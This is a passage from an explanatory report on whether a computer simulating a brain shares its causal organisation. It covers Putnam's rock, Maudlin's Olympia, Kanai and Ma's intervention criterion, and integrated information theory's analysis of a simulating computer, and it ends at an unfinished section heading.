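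Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account is not general enough, leaves important relations unclear and does not stop the triviality arguments. He adds that this matters to cognitive science, which hopes to explain minds by the computations that brains carry out. If people's interests or interpretations help determine whether something computes, such an explanation already assumes the minds it was supposed to explain.

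Searle thinks that whether something computes does depend on observers. He accepts that a tighter definition of computation that required causal relations between a program's states would probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that a voltage counts as a 1 only because someone has assigned it that role, whereas a heart pumps blood whatever anyone believes. He takes an example from the philosopher Ned Block, in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits.

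Searle is right that we choose the labels, but a gate built to respond differently to 4 and 7 volts will do so whichever one we call 1. Kanai and Ma distinguish implementation from intrinsic realisation, which requires each group of physical states that counts as one computational state to make a difference to how the system behaves when disturbed. The two voltages meet this requirement, but the group "s1, s3, s5 or s7" does not, because those four states have no shared effect on the rock's behaviour that s2 lacks.

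Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, gives an argument that avoids most of these problems. He claims only that, over a limited time, any open physical system goes through the sequence of states an automaton visits on one fixed input, not that a rock implements the whole automaton. Suppose a robot is conscious because of the program it runs, and we record everything its sensors receive for a while. With that input fixed, the program's states form an unbranching chain, which Putnam's table maps onto a rock. If going through those states is enough for experience, the rock has the robot's experiences. Bishop considers that absurd, so he rejects the assumption that running the program made the robot conscious.

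Chalmers would answer that a trace is not an implementation, because the rock lacks the states that the robot would have entered on other inputs. Bishop had already disputed the relevance of such states in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), a reply to Chalmers. The difficulty goes back to the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who proposed that two systems with exactly the same physical activity over some period have the same experience during it. If you cut a connection in the robot that is idle during this run but would have carried a signal on some other input, everything that happens in the robot stays the same. Yet the robot has lost one of its transitions, so strictly it no longer implements the program, and it is hard to see how cutting an idle connection could end a feeling.

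Chalmers acknowledges the problem and says that it needs separate treatment. He adds only that such transitions are part of what makes something a computation, which does not explain why experience should depend on them. Still, Bishop needs more than Maudlin's principle to extend his argument to a rock. The principle covers a robot with its idle wires cut, because its activity has not changed, but a rock's activity is nothing like a robot's. Bishop therefore has to assume that on a computational view only the sequence of states matters, which Chalmers denies. Rejecting the idea that experience depends on what would have happened would also conflict with IIT, whose proponents hold that a silent neuron contributes to experience if it could have fired.

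A rock that only goes through the right sequence of states lacks the robot's causal organisation, just as a recording of spikes lacks the brain's, whatever the answer is about experience.

### Testing the stored-program computer

The case that the neural simulation from the start of this report carries out its computation is much stronger than the case for the rock. Before the run begins, the program fixes which memory cells hold neuron A's state and which hold neuron B's. The same pairing works for every input and starting state, including those that never occur, without later adjustment. Each neuron also has its own memory cells, which meets Chalmers's requirement for separate regions.

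The pairing holds only at the end of each simulated millisecond, because while the processor works through its list, some neurons have their new values and others still have their old ones. Chalmers's definition allows for this, because it requires the right state to cause the right next state and sets no limit on the number of physical steps in between. The pairing also depends on an intact program and a steady power supply, but a brain's transitions similarly depend on a steady blood supply.

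Data can also move around in memory. With virtual memory, an operating system moves data to wherever there is free space and keeps a pointer to the current address, so B's voltage may have no permanent location. Chalmers suggests first showing that the machine implements a larger computation that includes the pointers, then showing mathematically how that computation contains the neural one.

Some programs assign no region to certain parts of the brain. The LineShine test, for example, regenerated synapses from a formula instead of storing them. This is acceptable if the synapses never change, because their strengths are then part of the fixed rules and only the neurons need entries in the list. Synapses that change through learning need their own entries and regions.

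A computer that passes this test will usually be implementing other computations too, such as a clock or an email program. Chalmers doesn't see this as a problem. Whether the machine implements each computation doesn't depend on which ones we are interested in discussing.

### One processor in the middle

Chalmers argues in *The Conscious Mind* that a computer running a neuron-by-neuron simulation contains "real causation going on between voltages in various circuits", in the same pattern as the causation between neurons. An obvious worry is that these voltages never act on one another directly. Chalmers answers it with a thought experiment based on Searle's Chinese room. In Searle's original, a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent Chinese answers by following a rule book for manipulating symbols.

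Chalmers starts with the brain of a Chinese speaker. Demons replace the neurons one by one, each taking in signals from its neighbours, working out what its neuron would have done and signalling in turn. Then one demon takes over from two neighbouring demons and keeps track of both neurons on slips of paper. The mergers continue until a single demon runs around the skull updating billions of slips, each lying where its neuron used to be. Each slip affects how the demon changes neighbouring slips, so the slips still depend on one another as the neurons did. Chalmers calls the demon "a kind of causal facilitator".

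A stored-program computer has the same arrangement, with the processor as the demon and the memory cells as the slips. On this view the processor is one link in the chain from A to B, like a postal worker who carries every letter in a village. If Ann's letter makes Bob angry, Ann has still caused his anger, even though the same worker carries everyone else's letters.

The opposing argument is that the computer's hardware has a different causal structure from the brain. When two inputs reach a neuron, both currents flow into the same membrane and add up there, whereas in the computer an arithmetic circuit that belongs to neither input does the adding. In a diagram that places each physical event in space and time, with arrows from causes to effects, the brain's arrows run from each neuron to its own targets, while nearly all of the computer's run through one hub. That hub would have the same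 wiring if the program were simulating a storm. *Failed States Part 3* (2019), a post on the blog Logos Con Carne, concludes that the brain's pattern exists only in the abstraction that the computer executes.

The postal worker comparison also understates the processor's role, because a postal worker delivers a letter without reading it, while the processor computes whether B fires. In a brain, neuron B does that itself, but in the computer B's memory cells only hold the result. Chalmers replies that the demon's own nature is irrelevant, since a simple look-up table could do its job. That deals with the worry that the demon's mind might be the one having the experiences, but the computation still happens outside B.

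Even so, the pattern doesn't exist only in a description. In the worked example, changing A's mark to "silent" kept B from firing, and it would do so even if nobody knew that the cells stood for neurons. The same isn't true of Putnam's rock. The processor also updates every neuron by the same mechanism at each step, so the computer would probably meet the uniformity requirement that Chalmers suggested for excluding fakes.

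Chalmers's definition requires separate regions for the states but doesn't restrict the routes between them. If a critic added the requirement that each influence have its own route, an ordinary computer would not meet the definition. Chalmers deliberately leaves that requirement out because he thinks the routes make no difference to the mind. IIT's proponents think they do, and they base their calculation for a stored-program computer on the hardware's own routes.

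Harnad (2012) makes the simulated-hurricane objection with a furnace, which cannot heat a real house if it exists only in a simulation. He says the only reason we imagine thinking is different is that nobody but the thinker can observe it. Causal organisation leaves out powers such as heating, so he can accept that the memory cells depend on one another as neurons do. He claims that this dependence is not enough for a mind, but the fact that only the thinker can observe thought does not show this.

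### What universal computation does and does not prove

Alan Turing proved that a single Turing machine, given the right program, can simulate any other. Ordinary computers can too, within the limits of their speed and memory. People with a background in computing sometimes conclude from this that if a special chip could reproduce the brain's causal structure, an ordinary computer could do so by simulating the chip.

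Turing's theorem does not show that a simulation has the causal structure of what it simulates, because the theorem is about which computations a machine can perform, not which of its physical parts act on which. Before building a new chip, engineers routinely simulate it on an existing computer. The simulation predicts what each gate will do, but no wire inside the computer runs from one simulated gate to the next. Anyone who says that simulating a causal structure is the same as having it is assuming what the two sides dispute.

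The mistake is easy to miss because "structure" can mean two things. If it means that the stored state of one gate depends on the stored states of others, a gate-by-gate simulation does reproduce it, because the program passes the test for implementation. Universality alone would not have guaranteed that. If it means the physical connections between components, the simulation does not reproduce it, because running a program does not give an ordinary computer the chip's connections. Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market, but he does not think this shows that a computer has a mind.

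A running simulation applies one particular set of rules and would apply the same rules to any other starting state. People who doubt simulated minds sometimes mistakenly compare it to a looped animation of recorded spikes. Many different sets of rules would produce the same frames, so the animation doesn't determine which computation, if any, is taking place.

Universality also does not determine which program the computer runs. It guarantees that some program gives the same outputs as the brain, if what the brain does is computable. One such program might keep a cell for every neuron and update them all in step, while another might reach the same answers by a shorter method in which no cell corresponds to any neuron. Only the first implements the neural computation, but we could not tell from the outputs which one the computer was running.

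## Testing the internal workings by interfering with them

When a computer's outputs cannot show which of two programs it is running, changing something inside the program while it runs may show it. Neuroscientists study circuits this way by silencing or stimulating some cells and recording what happens in others. Kanai and Ma turn this method into a criterion for when a machine has the same causal organisation as a brain, and illustrate it with a system small enough to work out by hand.

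### A system with two variables

The system has two variables, x and y, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step it receives an input u, also 0 or 1, and its output is the current value of x. The next values, x′ and y′, are

x′ = y

y′ = x XOR u

XOR, short for "exclusive or", gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. So at each step, x takes y's old value, and y takes x's old value, flipped if the input is 1. Suppose x and y both start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.

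| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| y | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x, the output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Output if we hold y at 0 from step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output if we set y to 0 at step 1 only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first input makes y equal to 1 at step 1. That 1 passes to x at step 2, back to y at step 3 and to x again at step 4, so a single input keeps affecting the output at every second step. If we hold y at 0, x copies only zeros and the output never rises. If we set y to 0 only at step 1, the change travels round the loop and alters the output at steps 2 and 4 but not at steps 3 and 5.

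### Four machines with the same output

Kanai and Ma compare four machines that could stand in for this system. All four produce 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 for the inputs above.

| Machine | How it works | Right output for other inputs? | What happens if we try to hold y at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register machine | Keeps x and y in two memory registers and overwrites them at each step | Yes | We fix one register, and the output stays at 0, as in the original |
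| Unfolded circuit | Has a separate component for x and for y at every step, with no loops | Yes, up to a set number of steps | We have to fix a different component for each step |
| Lookup table | Stores the output for every possible history of inputs | Yes, if it covers every history | It has no y to hold |
| Recording player | Plays back one stored list of outputs | No | It has no y to hold |

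The recording player fails even if we change only its input. If the first input had been 0, the original would have produced 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, but the player would still produce 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1.

The lookup table passes every test of inputs and outputs, but it needs 63 entries to cover five steps and more than 10³⁰ to cover 100. Interfering with the table shows how it differs from the original. Suppose we change the entry for step 2 from 1 to 0. The table gives a wrong answer at step 2, but its later outputs stay the same, including the 1 at step 4. In the original, setting x to 0 at step 2 also changes the output at step 4, because the later value depends on the earlier one. The table's entries do not depend on one another. Kanai and Ma allow that someone could build a table with parts that behave like x and y, but it would then be a working copy of the mechanism.

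The unfolded circuit is the hardest case. For this run it has 12 components, x₀ to x₅ and y₀ to y₅, and computes each once. Setting y₁ to 0 has the same effect as setting y to 0 at step 1 in the original. Only a lasting intervention separates the two, because holding y at 0 throughout this run means fixing four components, y₁ to y₄, in the unfolded circuit but only one register in the register machine. The unfolding argument against IIT relies on such pairs of circuits because they behave identically.

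One could reply that the unfolded circuit has every dependency that the run requires and lacks only a single part that lasts from one step to the next. Kanai and Ma do not claim that this part matters for consciousness. But if theories that tie consciousness to feedback loops are right, it does matter, and the unfolded circuit lacks something essential.

### The criterion

Kanai and Ma call their criterion intrinsic causal-computational realization. A machine meets it if its states, inputs, possible interventions and possible measurements pair off one to one with those of the brain, and the pairing satisfies four conditions:

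1. **Physical realization.** The states and the changes between them have to happen in a physical machine.
2. **Transitions preserved.** If some state of the brain leads to another under a given input and intervention, the paired state of the machine has to lead to the paired next state under the paired input and intervention.
3. **Counterfactuals preserved.** Every measurement has to give the matching series of results under every intervention, including those that nobody carries out. This covers measurements of several parts at once.
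4. **Adequate boundary.** The machine needs a counterpart for everything that belongs to the organisation in question. If hormones or signals from the body are part of it, copying the neurons alone will not do.

The criterion also keeps the requirement that ruled out Putnam's rock, that the states be real distinctions in the machine.

Kanai and Ma use this to prove a preservation theorem. Let K(P) be the causal organisation of a system P, and let Q be a property such as being in pain. The theorem assumes that Q depends only on causal organisation, so some rule F gives Q(P) = F(K(P)) for every system. If a machine M meets the criterion for a brain B, then K(M) and K(B) have the same structure. F gives the same result for the same structure, so Q(M) = Q(B), which means the machine is in pain exactly when the brain is.

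The proof is short because the conclusion follows directly from the definitions, as the two researchers say. Similarly, if the cost of posting a parcel depends only on its weight, two parcels of equal weight cost the same to post. The doubtful part is the assumption that experience depends only on organisation. Someone who thinks that pain depends on the chemistry of nerve cells will reject it, and the theorem gives them no reason to change their mind. The theorem also doesn't explain why any organisation should come with experience.

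### Why a stored-program computer may or may not pass

For the two-variable system, an ordinary computer can pass easily, because Kanai and Ma allow the two registers to be memory cells that a clocked mechanism updates. They do not say that ordinary computers as a class pass or fail.

The same computer could fail the test if it ran a different program. When both variables start at 0, the output is 1 exactly when there is an odd number of 1s among the inputs two steps back, four steps back, six steps back and so on. A programmer could therefore store the past inputs and count the 1s at those steps. The outputs would be right for every input, but no memory cell would hold y, so an assessor could not hold y at 0. A brain simulation could take similar shortcuts in some places and not in others.

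The hardware also matters, because Kanai and Ma require physical processes in the machine to support each transition. They suggest that a unit could be a combination of hardware elements, whereas IIT's proponents start from the individual elements. If the target organisation includes exact timing or flows of energy, a computer that copies only the logic would not meet the boundary condition.

### Olympia and the idle machinery

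The criterion depends heavily on what would happen if someone interfered, even when nobody does. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) had already used an imaginary machine to argue that experience cannot depend on such hypotheticals.

He begins with Klara, a clockwork machine running a program that, by assumption, produces a toothache. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, each full for 1 or empty for 0. Suppose we record which trough Klara visits at each step of one run and what happens there. We then rearrange the troughs so that the same run goes from left to right, using pipes to connect troughs that stand in for one Klara visited more than once. A simple mechanical arm can now replay the recorded run by moving along the row, filling some troughs and draining others on a fixed schedule, whatever the troughs contain.

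Maudlin then gives each trough its own complete copy of Klara, set to the state Klara had reached at that step and held still by a block of wood between its gears. A chain joins the block to a float in the trough. If the water level differs from its level in the recorded run, the float moves, the chain pulls out the block, and that copy takes over while the arm stops. He calls the whole assembly Olympia. It would respond correctly to any starting memory, so by the usual standard it runs Klara's program. But when it starts with the recorded memory, no float moves, and every copy of Klara stands still.

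If running the right program is enough for a toothache, Olympia has one. If experience at a given time depends only on physical activity at that time, the arm would still have the toothache after someone removed all the copies, because the copies were inactive. But the arm alone does only trivial computing, so a computational theory of consciousness should not count it as conscious. These claims can't all be true, and Maudlin rejects the claim that running the right program is enough.

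The computationalist might prefer to give up the claim about present activity, but Maudlin describes two small changes that make this seem hard to accept. In one, somebody hangs a thin piece of metal between the frozen gears of each copy. The metal touches nothing, but it would jam the gears if the wooden block came out. Olympia no longer runs the program, so adding the metal should make the toothache vanish. In the other, the chains slowly rust. On the day they become too weak to pull out the blocks, the toothache should stop, although nothing in the working parts has changed.

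Maudlin leaves open that a silicon brain, or one made of water pipes, might be conscious. He suggests that the physical activity of a conscious system has to support its counterfactuals directly, as it does in a brain. In Olympia, by contrast, the arm supplies the activity and the frozen copies support the counterfactuals.

### Do the replies work?

Barnes (1991) argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that Olympia isn't computing during the recorded run, because the input has to be an active cause of the computing. The arm follows its schedule whatever is in the troughs. Barnes's account fits this case well, but it's hard to say what makes a cause active. For example, a neuron may stay silent because another neuron stayed silent, even though a silent neuron sends no signal.

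Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, proposes that a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, and that computational activity consists only of changes in the material that carries it out. On this account, a rusty chain limits the inputs that Olympia can handle but does not affect what is going on now. But the account needs to set a minimum range of inputs that a system must handle, since the arm handles one input perfectly and nobody wants to say that it computes.

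Klein returned to the problem in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015), which treats Olympia as one of Turing's oracle machines. An oracle machine can consult a source of answers that it does not compute itself, and Olympia's arm gets its moves from a run that Klara has already done. On this view, Olympia still computes, but differently from Klara. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) suggests that consciousness would not depend on Olympia's kind of computation.

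Kanai and Ma require that the part carrying a counterfactual be active in the actual run. In the register machine, we would test the counterfactual by changing the register for y, which the machine reads and writes at every step. Olympia's frozen copies carry nearly all of its counterfactuals but do nothing, so they don't count. (Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, but in Maudlin's design the arm moves and the copies stand still.) Olympia therefore fails the criterion with or without the extra pieces of metal, and whether or not the chains rust.

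This deals with the Olympia case but creates a problem for ordinary brains. Suppose neuron A has a synapse onto neuron B and does not fire for half a second. Cutting the synapse would change nothing during that time, so by the same standard the synapse seems idle. If idle synapses don't count, the brain's causal organisation changes with every spike. Two simulations with identical results could also get different verdicts. One program might go through all of B's synapses at each step, adding zero for A's, while another might process a synapse only when a spike arrives. During that half second, A's synapse is used only in the first program. Kanai and Ma's rule could count a part as active if it does something over several minutes, but that length of time would need to be justified, since the toothache is happening now.

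Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) present a harder case in *Does neural computation feel like something?* They simulated a tiny visual system with two input nodes and five neurons. Green light switched on both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light switched on one node and made only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded every neuron's voltage under green light, then added a simulated voltage clamp set to reproduce those voltages. A voltage clamp is a laboratory device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects whatever current is needed to keep it at a chosen value.

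When Gidon and colleagues showed the system red light with the clamp on, the clamp supplied the missing current and all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they showed it green light, the neurons already had the prescribed voltages, so the clamp injected no current. The neurons drove one another exactly as they would have without the clamp, but they could no longer have done anything else. The researchers call the clamp a counterfactual eraser. If experience depends on the computation, and the computation depends on what the neurons could have done instead, then the clamp changes the experience even when it injects no current.

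The rule that excludes Olympia's frozen copies does not settle this case, because here the neurons that carry the counterfactuals are all active. The rule seems to exclude the clamp from the system, since the clamp is idle and removing it would not change the current activity. The neurons then keep their organisation, and the experience should be unchanged. But if an assessor changes one neuron while the clamp is on, the clamp will push it back and the system will fail the test.

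A defender of the criterion could compare the clamp to packaging. A wine glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if you drop it. Likewise, the neurons are still disposed to affect one another, although the clamp would stop them. This answer is reasonable, but it requires the assessor to decide which parts belong to the system before interfering with it, and the four conditions give only partial guidance on how to do that.

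The view that only the activity matters is no easier to accept. In *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022), the same three researchers imagined recording every neuron in a person's brain during an experience and playing the activity back into the same neurons. If the activity is enough, the playback should produce the experience even after someone disconnects and scatters the neurons, which is hard to believe.

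Experiments may also be able to test Maudlin's claim about present activity. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) reports that researchers are testing IIT's claim that silent neurons contribute to experience. IIT also predicts that changing the connections in the right part of the brain should change experience even if the activity stays the same. If experiments confirmed this prediction, Maudlin's Olympia argument would be much weaker.

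### Running the test on a simulated brain

An assessor can test a real simulation by repeating an experiment that neuroscientists have done on living tissue, such as silencing a region with light or stimulating a few chosen cells. The assessor makes the same change to the simulated cells and compares the effects elsewhere in the simulation with those the neuroscientists recorded.

Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, show how much interfering with a circuit can add to ordinary recordings. They built two artificial circuits, each with two areas, A and B, of 250 spiking neurons. In one circuit, signals run only from A to B, while in the other, B also sends signals back to A. Recordings of the two circuits look almost identical, because in both, the areas become active together in about half of the trials. But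 silencing B lowers how often A becomes active by 3% in the two-way circuit and has no effect on it in the one-way circuit.

The team then trained model networks on the normal recordings and checked whether they could predict the effects of silencing or stimulating B. One was a generic network of a kind neuroscientists often use. The other had biological constraints: its neurons fired in spikes, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited them all, and inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area. The generic network matched the normal recordings slightly better. But when the team interfered with B, the generic network's predictions of how often A would become active were wrong by 48.5% on average, compared with 7% for the constrained network.

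Sourmpis and colleagues repeated the test with recordings from mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. The models had to predict how silencing a brain area would change the licking. The average error was 21% for the generic network and 16% for the constrained one. The gap is smaller, but the generic network again predicted the effects of interference less accurately despite fitting normal activity better. A close match to recordings of an undisturbed brain is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has the brain's causal organisation.

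Such experiments are still needed even when the wiring diagram is known. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the fly's connectome shows the routes by which neurons can affect one another, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. They propose combining the wiring with new experiments to estimate those strengths.

The test should use interventions that the modellers did not use to build the simulation, since a model built with data from a particular lesion can match that lesion's effects for the wrong reasons. The assessor should also measure several places at once and repeat each intervention to allow for noise. For a human brain, the comparison data would have to come mostly from strokes, surgery and stimulation through the skull, which affect far more cells than an experimenter would choose.

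Something like Olympia could occur in practice. Programmers often save time by caching, which means storing a calculation's result and looking it up when the same inputs recur. If an assessor reruns a simulation from the same starting point, a program with a cache might replay the earlier run and start computing again only when something differs. Its answers would be correct, but during the replay no simulated neuron would affect any other. The assessor should turn the cache off, or at least find out which parts of the program are running.

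The two-variable system has four states and two possible inputs, so eight checks cover every transition. Nobody could check every state of a simulated human brain. But unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, someone assessing a simulation can read the program. If the same few lines of code update every neuron, a thorough test of those lines covers all 86 billion.

These interventions all act on the simulated neurons. Interfering with the hardware has very different effects. Cutting one nerve fibre in a brain deprives the cells it supplied of that input and leaves the rest of the brain working much as before, but damaging one adding circuit in the processor causes errors in every simulated neuron whose voltage is calculated with it.

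## Measuring what the computer's physical parts do to one another

Interfering with simulated neurons shows how the numbers in a computer's memory depend on one another. Proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) instead consider interventions on the hardware. On paper, they set its parts to a chosen state, work out which state comes next, and repeat this for every possible state. From the resulting table, they calculate how far the parts act as a single thing. Their result for a small stored-program computer is the most developed argument that a faithful brain simulation would lack the brain's consciousness.

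### What IIT requires of a conscious system

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from five properties, which they call axioms, that they consider undeniable in any experience. They match each axiom with a requirement that a physical system must meet to have an experience.

| Axiom | Example | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
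| Intrinsicality | The sight of a bedroom exists for the person who sees it | Its units must affect one another, not only things outside |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | Its present state must pick out a specific past state and next state |
| Integration | The left and right halves of the view are not two experiences | The whole must do something that its parts do not do separately |
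| Exclusion | The view includes both halves but not the wall behind the viewer's head | It must consist of a definite set of units at a definite grain |
| Composition | The view contains a body, a bed, and the body's being on the bed | Subsets of its units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

According to the theory, a unit exists physically if something can affect it and it can affect something, as an experimenter could show by manipulating and observing it. What the unit is made of does not otherwise matter.

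Albantakis and colleagues call the step from axioms to requirements an inference to a good explanation, which is weaker than a proof. Someone could agree that experience is unified and still doubt that IIT's measure captures its unity. The philosopher Tim Bayne argued in 2018 that some of the axioms are not self-evident and that others are too weak to constrain a theory.

### From a wiring diagram to a number

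The calculation has six steps:

1. List the units of a candidate system and the states each can be in. Hold everything outside the candidate fixed in its present state.
2. Put the units into every possible state in turn and record the probability of each next state. Watching the system run is not enough, because it might never enter some of its states.
3. Find the past state and the next state that the present state specifies most strongly. The score for a next state is p × log₂(p / q), where p is its probability given the present state and q is its average probability over all possible present states. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. Multiplying by p lowers the score if the outcome is still uncertain. A similar formula scores past states.
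4. Divide the units into parts and replace the signals that cross between the parts with random noise, in one direction or both. If the cut lowers the probability of the specified state from p to r, the loss is p × log₂(p / r). Try every possible cut and find the weakest point, where the loss is smallest. The loss there is the system integrated information, φs. If the losses for the past state and the next state differ, φs is the smaller one.
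5. Do all this for every set of units. A set whose φs is higher than that of any overlapping set is a complex.
6. Within a complex, find every subset of units that has an irreducible cause and effect of its own. Each is a distinction. Where the causes or effects of distinctions involve the same units in the same states, a relation binds them. The total for all distinctions and relations is Φ, which IIT takes as the amount of consciousness.

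Step 5 determines what counts as one conscious thing. Albantakis and colleagues give an example in which three units, a, B and C, all interact. Unit a alone has a φs of 0.06, a and B together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has the highest φs, so it is the complex, and C is outside it even though C affects the pair.

### Two units worked by hand

Suppose units A and B copy each other's present value at every step. In a one-way chain, B copies A, but A becomes 0 or 1 at random. The table shows what happens when we set the units to each possible state, with A's value first.

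| Present state | Next state, copying pair | Next state, one-way chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 1 |

From the present state 1, 0, the copying pair is certain to go to 0, 1. That state would have a probability of one quarter by chance, so the pair's score is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2 bits. From the same state, the chain may go to 0, 1 or 1, 1, each with a probability of one half, so its score for either is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 bits. The scores for past states are also 2 bits for the pair and 0.5 bits for the chain.

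Now cut the connections one at a time.

| Connection replaced with noise | Loss in the copying pair | Loss in the one-way chain |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| From B to A | 1 bit | 0 |

In the copying pair, cutting either connection leaves one unit's next value to chance, which halves the probability of the correct outcome. Because every cut lowers this probability, φs is above zero. Neither unit acts on itself, so neither is a complex alone, and the pair is one complex. In the chain, A controls B completely, but B has no effect on A. Cutting B's influence on A therefore changes nothing, and φs is zero.

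The copying pair has two distinctions. A's present value fixes what B was and will be, and B's present value does the same for A. Considering both units together adds nothing, and no relation connects the two distinctions because they concern different units. The pair's Φ is therefore above zero but very small.

According to the published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, every system without loops has a φs of zero, as the chain does, and cannot be conscious, however complicated its behaviour.

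### A four-unit system and the computer that simulates it

Findlay and colleagues made the same calculation for two systems that behave identically, publishing the result in 2024 and revising it in 2025. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, by Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, summarises the result with diagrams.

The simulated system, PQRS, has four on/off units, P, Q, R and S. The simulator is a model of a simple stored-program computer built from 117 units. Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the present state of the simulation. Program and instruction registers hold the rule for PQRS, a list of which state follows which. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects one of several stored values, uses the present state to pick the next one from the list. Buffers hold this result until a clock lets the data registers change. The computer needs eight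 updates to simulate one step of PQRS. After that, the two systems go through the same states indefinitely.

Findlay and colleagues claim only that the computer is functionally equivalent to its target, but at the level of the four units it also has the causal organisation that Chalmers asks for. P′ has its own register. If someone changed that register's value between cycles, the multiplexer would look up the state that follows the altered one, and the registers would go on to hold the states that PQRS would have reached after the same change.

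| | PQRS | The computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates for each simulated step | 1 | 8 |
| φs of the whole | above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | high for its size | 6 or less in each complex |

PQRS is a single complex with many distinctions and relations. Its four units have 15 nonempty subsets, each of which could be a distinction, and relations could bind any of the 32,767 possible groups of those distinctions, so even a system this small can have an elaborate structure. The computer has 29 times as many units but splits into 24 small complexes, each with few distinctions and relations. This is true across the states of the two systems.

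The clock is one reason a computer can fail to form a single whole in this way. In an ordinary design, the clock controls when the registers change, and nothing in the registers affects the clock. Any set of units that includes a clock and the parts it drives is like the one-way chain, because a cut in the direction from those parts back to the clock changes nothing.

The team then had the computer simulate a different system, WXYZ, whose four units follow Rule 110, a rule for a row of on/off cells. Each cell's next state depends on its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour, and it is on unless the three are 111, 100 or 000. WXYZ has a very different cause-effect structure from PQRS, but the computer's complexes remain as simple as before when it simulates WXYZ. So two systems can do the same thing with different cause-effect structures, and a computer's structure can stay almost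 the same when it runs a different simulation.

Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) conclude from this, in *Only what exists can cause*, that the computer does not exist as one thing in its own right and is only an aggregate of "dust" that people find useful. Each small complex would still have a slight experience, as Tononi and Koch suspected in 2014, and *AI and Consciousness* reports that, according to IIT, some current AI systems are already at least a little conscious. But a simulated person would not be conscious in the way the original is, because none of the small complexes has anything to do with the person.

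*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the theory as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it separates what a machine can do from whether it is conscious. According to Albantakis, intelligence and consciousness go together in animals because animals have to build their circuits under biological constraints, and integrated circuits are an efficient way to be intelligent under those constraints. In computer experiments with simple agents that evolve small neural networks, integrated information rose over the generations when the environment was complex enough. On this account, engineers who don't face the same limits can build intelligent machines that aren't conscious.

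### Why grouping the gates did not help

We could instead describe the computer more coarsely, with P′, Q′, R′ and S′ as the only units and eight updates as one step. Its transition table would then be exactly that of PQRS, so the calculation would give the same Φ.

IIT allows coarse units, which can combine many small ones and update more slowly. Neurons may turn out to be such units in the brain. But IIT requires every coarse unit to be an integrated whole, so that no one can build a unified system from parts that lack unity. The multiplexer, not register P′, computes P's next value, and it cannot belong to P′ alone because it serves all four registers.

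Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why the computer failed at every coarser grain. The groups of gates that qualify as units do not correspond to the parts that matter to the simulation. The computer also sends its signals through a few shared circuits, and these bottlenecks prevent any large set of units from forming a complex with a high Φ.

A functionalist can reasonably ask what justifies the rule about coarse units. Experience may be unified, but nobody can tell by introspection whether the components of its physical basis are unified too. IIT's proponents adopt the rule to keep the theory consistent from one scale to the next. Without it, one could group the gates to suit whatever program was running, which would bring back some of the arbitrariness that made Putnam's rock a problem.

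### Who chooses the units?

Kanai and Ma would allow a unit to combine several hardware elements. They object that IIT's choice of the individual elements as units relies on an outside viewpoint, which the theory is supposed to avoid. They suggest that some combinations might capture a system's own organisation better than the individual elements do.

Changing how we describe the copying pair can turn one complex into two. Suppose we describe it with A and a new variable C instead of A and B, where C is 0 when A and B match and 1 when they differ. When A and B swap values, whether they match stays the same, so C never changes. A keeps its value if C is 0 and flips if C is 1. The new description loses no information, because A and C together determine B, and it predicts the same future. But C now affects A while A has no effect on C, so cutting the connection from A to C makes no difference.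 The φs of the pair is therefore zero, and the pair splits into two complexes of one unit each.

IIT's proponents reply that they try to start from the smallest units that one can manipulate and observe, to leave nothing out. If A and B are two voltages, you can flip A by changing one of them, but to flip A without altering C you have to change both. That is a good reason to regard A and B as the real units, but it concerns what an experimenter can do from outside. Albantakis and colleagues define physical existence in those terms, as a conscious observer would judge it.

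The 117 units are not the smallest ones either, because they are logic gates and a real gate usually contains several transistors. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a model will be neither complete nor atomic, and will capture only the relevant features. Findlay and colleagues therefore analysed one reasonable model of a computer rather than intervening on a physical chip. But Kanai and Ma have not produced an alternative set of units in which the computer forms a large complex. Until someone does, their objection weakens IIT's conclusion but does not overturn it.

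### Why only one grain?

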